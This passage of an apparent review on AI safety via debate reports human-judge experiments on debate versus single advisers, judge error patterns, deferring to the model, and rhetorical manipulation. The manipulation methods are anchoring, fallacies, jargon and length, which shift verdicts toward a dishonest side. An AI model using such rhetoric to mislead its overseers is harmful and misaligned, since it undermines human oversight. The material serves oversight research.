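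Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, and each judge saw only one debate. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research and then lost interest. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater insisted that supersonic airliners had never worked reliably, so there was nothing to ban. Judges could not ask the debaters questions or look anything up.

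| | Verdicts | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, accuracy rose significantly after a debate (p < 0.01 for Rahman and colleagues, and p = 0.028 for Carro and colleagues after correction for multiple tests). It did not rise with a single adviser.

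The evidence that debate is better than an adviser is stronger in the COVID-19 study, where final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate (p < 0.01). But the study's 896 verdicts came from only 68 people, so they are not all independent.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, a significant gain in only one group does not prove that the groups differ. Their final accuracies are 8.9 points apart, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in four in groups of this size. The gains differ by 18.8 points, which would be less likely by chance (p is about 0.03 before any correction). However, the judges who saw a debate started with more wrong answers to correct. They also earned more, an average of £16.93 an hour against £11.48 for judges with a single adviser, which may have affected how hard they tried.

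Two more of Carro and colleagues' groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own. The three groups together had 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is smaller than the published 16 but much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

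Debate improved judges' accuracy by similar amounts in the two studies, 7 and 10 points. Their final accuracy differed more, probably because the COVID-19 judges knew more to begin with. Those judges could also ask questions and see sources, but neither study varied these features separately.

### Whether a correct rebuttal repairs a judge's mistake

In the theory, a second good reply makes it much harder for a liar to exploit a judge's errors. This assumes that a judge who is wrong at first will sometimes change their mind when someone argues for the right answer. Readers can calculate how often judges did so from the figures published in both studies. The table includes all 324 of Carro and colleagues' judges who read a debate.

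| | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (58 of 167) | 16% (25 of 157) |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than a single adviser did. Its advantage was that it led fewer judges to abandon a right answer.

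The adviser's figures in the COVID-19 study combine two situations. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, 75% of judges changed to the right answer. When the adviser was wrong and the judge was right, 51% changed to the wrong one. With someone arguing for each side, these shares fell to 45% and 15%. The opponent weakened the false case more than the true one, as the theory requires, but more than half of the judges who started out wrong stayed wrong after hearing someone argue for the right answer.

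Judges were less likely to correct mistakes they felt sure about. Among judges in the COVID-19 debates who were wrong at first, 62% of those with low confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 33% of those with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was not significant.

These rates do not show whether the honest debater addressed the judge's particular mistake. A judge may stay wrong because the rebuttal didn't address that mistake, or may understand a good rebuttal and reject it. Longer debates might help with the first problem, but Kenton and colleagues found that model judges did not do significantly better with three rounds than with one. Nobody has varied the number of replies in a controlled experiment with human judges.

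A debate can also harm judges who are already good at the task. Suppose it corrects a share c of wrong judges and misleads a share m of right ones. If a share a of judges is right beforehand, the share afterwards is

a(1−m) + (1−a)c

which is lower than a whenever a is above c/(c+m). This threshold is about 75% with the rates from the COVID-19 debates and 69% with those from Carro and colleagues.

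The rates would probably change for better-informed judges, so these thresholds are only rough. Still, they may help explain some mixed results with model judges. On Carro and colleagues' questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% before a debate to 79% afterwards, though this drop was not quite significant (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 also started at 85% but improved to 90% (p = 0.044), so debate does not always harm judges that start with high accuracy.

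### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Some of the judges' errors were predictable from their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues first asked each judge about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever developed a working supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often judges then answered the narrower question correctly, again for all 324 who read a debate.

| Belief about the general topic | Right before the debate | Right after |
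|---|---|---|
| True (181 judges) | 65% | 70% |
| False (143 judges) | 28% | 44% |

Judges with a false general belief gained more from the debate, but afterward they were still wrong more often than right, which is worse than chance. This suggests that their errors were systematic, although the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same debate twice.

Majority voting did not remove the error either. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. In half of the groups, most members had started with a false general belief. The majority vote after the debate was right in 42% of these groups and 83% of the others.

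Weighting votes by confidence gave the best overall result, 65.3% correct compared with 45.8% before the debate (p = 0.028), but only two more groups were right than with a plain majority vote. When most members of a group held a false belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which individual verdicts to trust. In the debate and discussion groups that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% confidence increased accuracy only to 75% and left just over a quarter of the verdicts.

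In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 with a single adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after a debate, which is slightly better.

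In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that figure is their final accuracy after a debate minus their final accuracy with an adviser. It is large mainly because advisers misled these judges, lowering their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Sceptical judges improved from 59.3% to 64.3% with an adviser. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher after a debate than with an adviser, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.2).

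People with mainstream views may have been easier to mislead because they were more willing to believe an adviser who cited scientific papers. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the difference between the two groups was not significant in a regression that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person (p = 0.13).

### How rhetoric and speaking order affect verdicts

The debaters in these studies had no special instructions to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one side does. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty. The judges knew the stories only from what the debaters told them.

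The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, while the other side's text stayed the same. They used four methods:

- repeating a point from the opening so that it would colour what followed (anchoring)
- using logical fallacies, such as presenting a false choice between two options
- adding technical or legal jargon
- writing at greater length

Each of 369 people judged one debate. Rewriting one side's arguments to include the manipulation shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), compared with rewriting neither side's. Switching which side's arguments were rewritten made about twice as much difference. For example, judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker's arguments were rewritten, and 50% of the time when the second speaker's were.

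No single method had a significant effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. About 80 judges saw each method, too few to measure effects of this size reliably. The longer arguments contained an extra reason supporting the accusation, so judges who found them more convincing may have been responding partly to that reason.

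It is unclear whether 8.6 points is a typical effect. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way, which may have made the effect larger than careless rhetoric would produce. But the debaters did not learn from people's verdicts, and a debater trained to win might find more effective methods.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side's arguments contained the manipulation, and 11% identified the method. Judges who identified the manipulative side ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Noticing manipulation may help people resist it, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, so judges may instead have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

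Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001), so they chose the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not that speaker was right. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The difference could therefore come from the stories instead, and four stories are too few to tell.

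Judges were right only about 52% of the time when the two figures are averaged, so having an opponent was not enough to give the truth a clear advantage in this test. The test was hard, with a plausible false suspect and manipulation in most of the debates, so it does not show that people generally cannot judge detective stories. Liu and colleagues noticed that judges who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other explanations. Pointing judges towards such evidence might help, but the researchers have not tested this.

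Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time and produced every debate in both orders, so neither position had a consistent advantage. Using both orders cancels a preference for the first speaker on average, but each judge's verdict can still depend on the order.

### When judges could simply trust the model

An adviser who is right half the time is easy to improve on. In practice, people will usually know that an AI system is right more often than that, so a judge could do well by accepting whatever it says. In a set-up called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Recchia and colleagues (2026) knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the adviser.

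Their work started from a 2022 report by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people could get useful work out of a model while catching its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answer to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the others, for an accuracy of 70%. Suppose also that a model is right on 75% of the questions, and is just as accurate on the ones this person doesn't know. If the person accepted the model's answers to those, they would be right on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of all the questions without checking any of the model's reasoning. They would catch the model's mistakes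 only on questions they could already answer, and a more capable model would make few mistakes on those questions.

The conversations about factual questions fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (p = 0.013), and they did best when they sent none. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so this does not prove that they were deferring to the model. In a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read, conversation length made no significant difference.

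In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, those who didn't were right 69% of the time, and the model alone was right 75% of the time. Only the participants who saw no debate did significantly worse than the model. The arguments may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer from the model.

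In the main experiment, which involved no debate, 106 people worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, a language invented on logical principles. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

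Participants without this guidance were right on 74% of questions, and those with it were right on 73% (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75%, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with the model.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was right, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. Still, people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. The research questions GPT-4 suggested were also mediocre. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

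A debate might have supplied the missing counterevidence, since an opponent has a reason to look for it. But a debate verdict would have to be quite accurate to justify overruling a good model. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a debate about each answer gives the right verdict 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 study. If the debate is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, the results for 1,000 answers would be as follows.

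| | Model right | Model wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sides with the model | 525 | 75 | 12.5% |
| Judge sides against the model | 225 | 175 | 44% |

Even when the judge sides against the model, the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Always following the judge would reduce accuracy from 75% to 70%. The debates would still help choose which answers to send to an expert, because the 400 disputed answers contain 70% of the mistakes. This estimate may be optimistic, because the model's mistakes probably occur on harder questions, where debates are also less reliable.

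Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off with model judges when one debater could choose its answer. Compared with open consultancy, debate made judges much more likely to reject the answer when it was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it when it was right. The better method depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

### Which quantities in the theory the experiments measure

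The experiments give the clearest evidence about the reward for honesty, meaning how much more often honest debaters win than dishonest ones. If e is the share of wrong verdicts, this gap is 1−2e. It differed greatly across the three experiments with debates.

| | Wrong verdicts after debate | Advantage of the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 30% | 40 points |
| Carro and colleagues, all who read a debate | 41% | 17 points |
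| Liu and colleagues | about 48% | about 4 points |

All three values are positive, so on average each set of judges would reward honesty. But the last is so close to zero that it could be due to chance. By the earlier formula, detecting the advantage takes about six times as many debates with Carro and colleagues' judges as with Rahman and colleagues', and over 100 times as many with Liu and colleagues'. A rhetorical shift of 8.6 points would be enough to remove the advantage in the second experiment if only the liar used it.

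When a single adviser defended a claim in the COVID-19 study, judges rejected 16% of the adviser's right answers and accepted 63% of the wrong ones. An honest adviser would therefore win 84% of the time and a dishonest one 63%. That gap of 21 percentage points is about half the advantage that honesty had in debate.

These figures measure judgments of whole debates, each containing many steps that the judge does not rule on separately. Using the 30% from the COVID-19 debates as the single-step error rate in the formula for a chain would wrongly imply that a sound ten-step argument passes only 3% of the time. No debater in these three experiments narrowed the dispute down to one small question, so the experiments have no equivalent of depth, branching or a margin for wrong sub-claims.

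The effect of steering was not measured either, since no debater could search for a step that would fool the judge. Liu and colleagues varied only how one side presented its case and kept the evidence almost the same. Their result shows that people's errors are partly predictable, but not how many places a liar could hide a flaw.

To separate random errors from systematic ones, researchers would need to have the same people judge the same debate more than once, or collect many verdicts on each debate. The effect of prior beliefs shows that some errors are systematic, but the rest could be either.

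The correlation between judges' errors is also uncertain. Carro and colleagues' groups of three could help to estimate it, but there were only 72 groups, so the majority's accuracy of 62.5% has a margin of error of about 11 points. That range is compatible with both independent and strongly correlated errors.

The evidence on whether a model can stand in for a human judge is slightly better. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims as their human judges, using the same debates. The model was right 69.8% of the time and the people 70.1%, but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. They would have agreed 58% of the time if their errors were unrelated, which puts the correlation between their errors at about 0.24. A model can therefore match people's average accuracy and still be a poor guide to which debates they will misjudge.

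A judge can also choose the right answer for a bad reason, as some students did when they rejected a flawed proof. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of oversight measure how often judges reach the right verdict, with little attention to whether they found the real flaw. The team provides long solutions from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields, with the errors marked by experts. In some of the datasets, experts labelled every sentence, including 2,282 sentences about surgery. The team mainly used the solutions to test language models, but researchers could use the same labels to count how often human judges accept a flawed sentence or reject a sound one during a debate.
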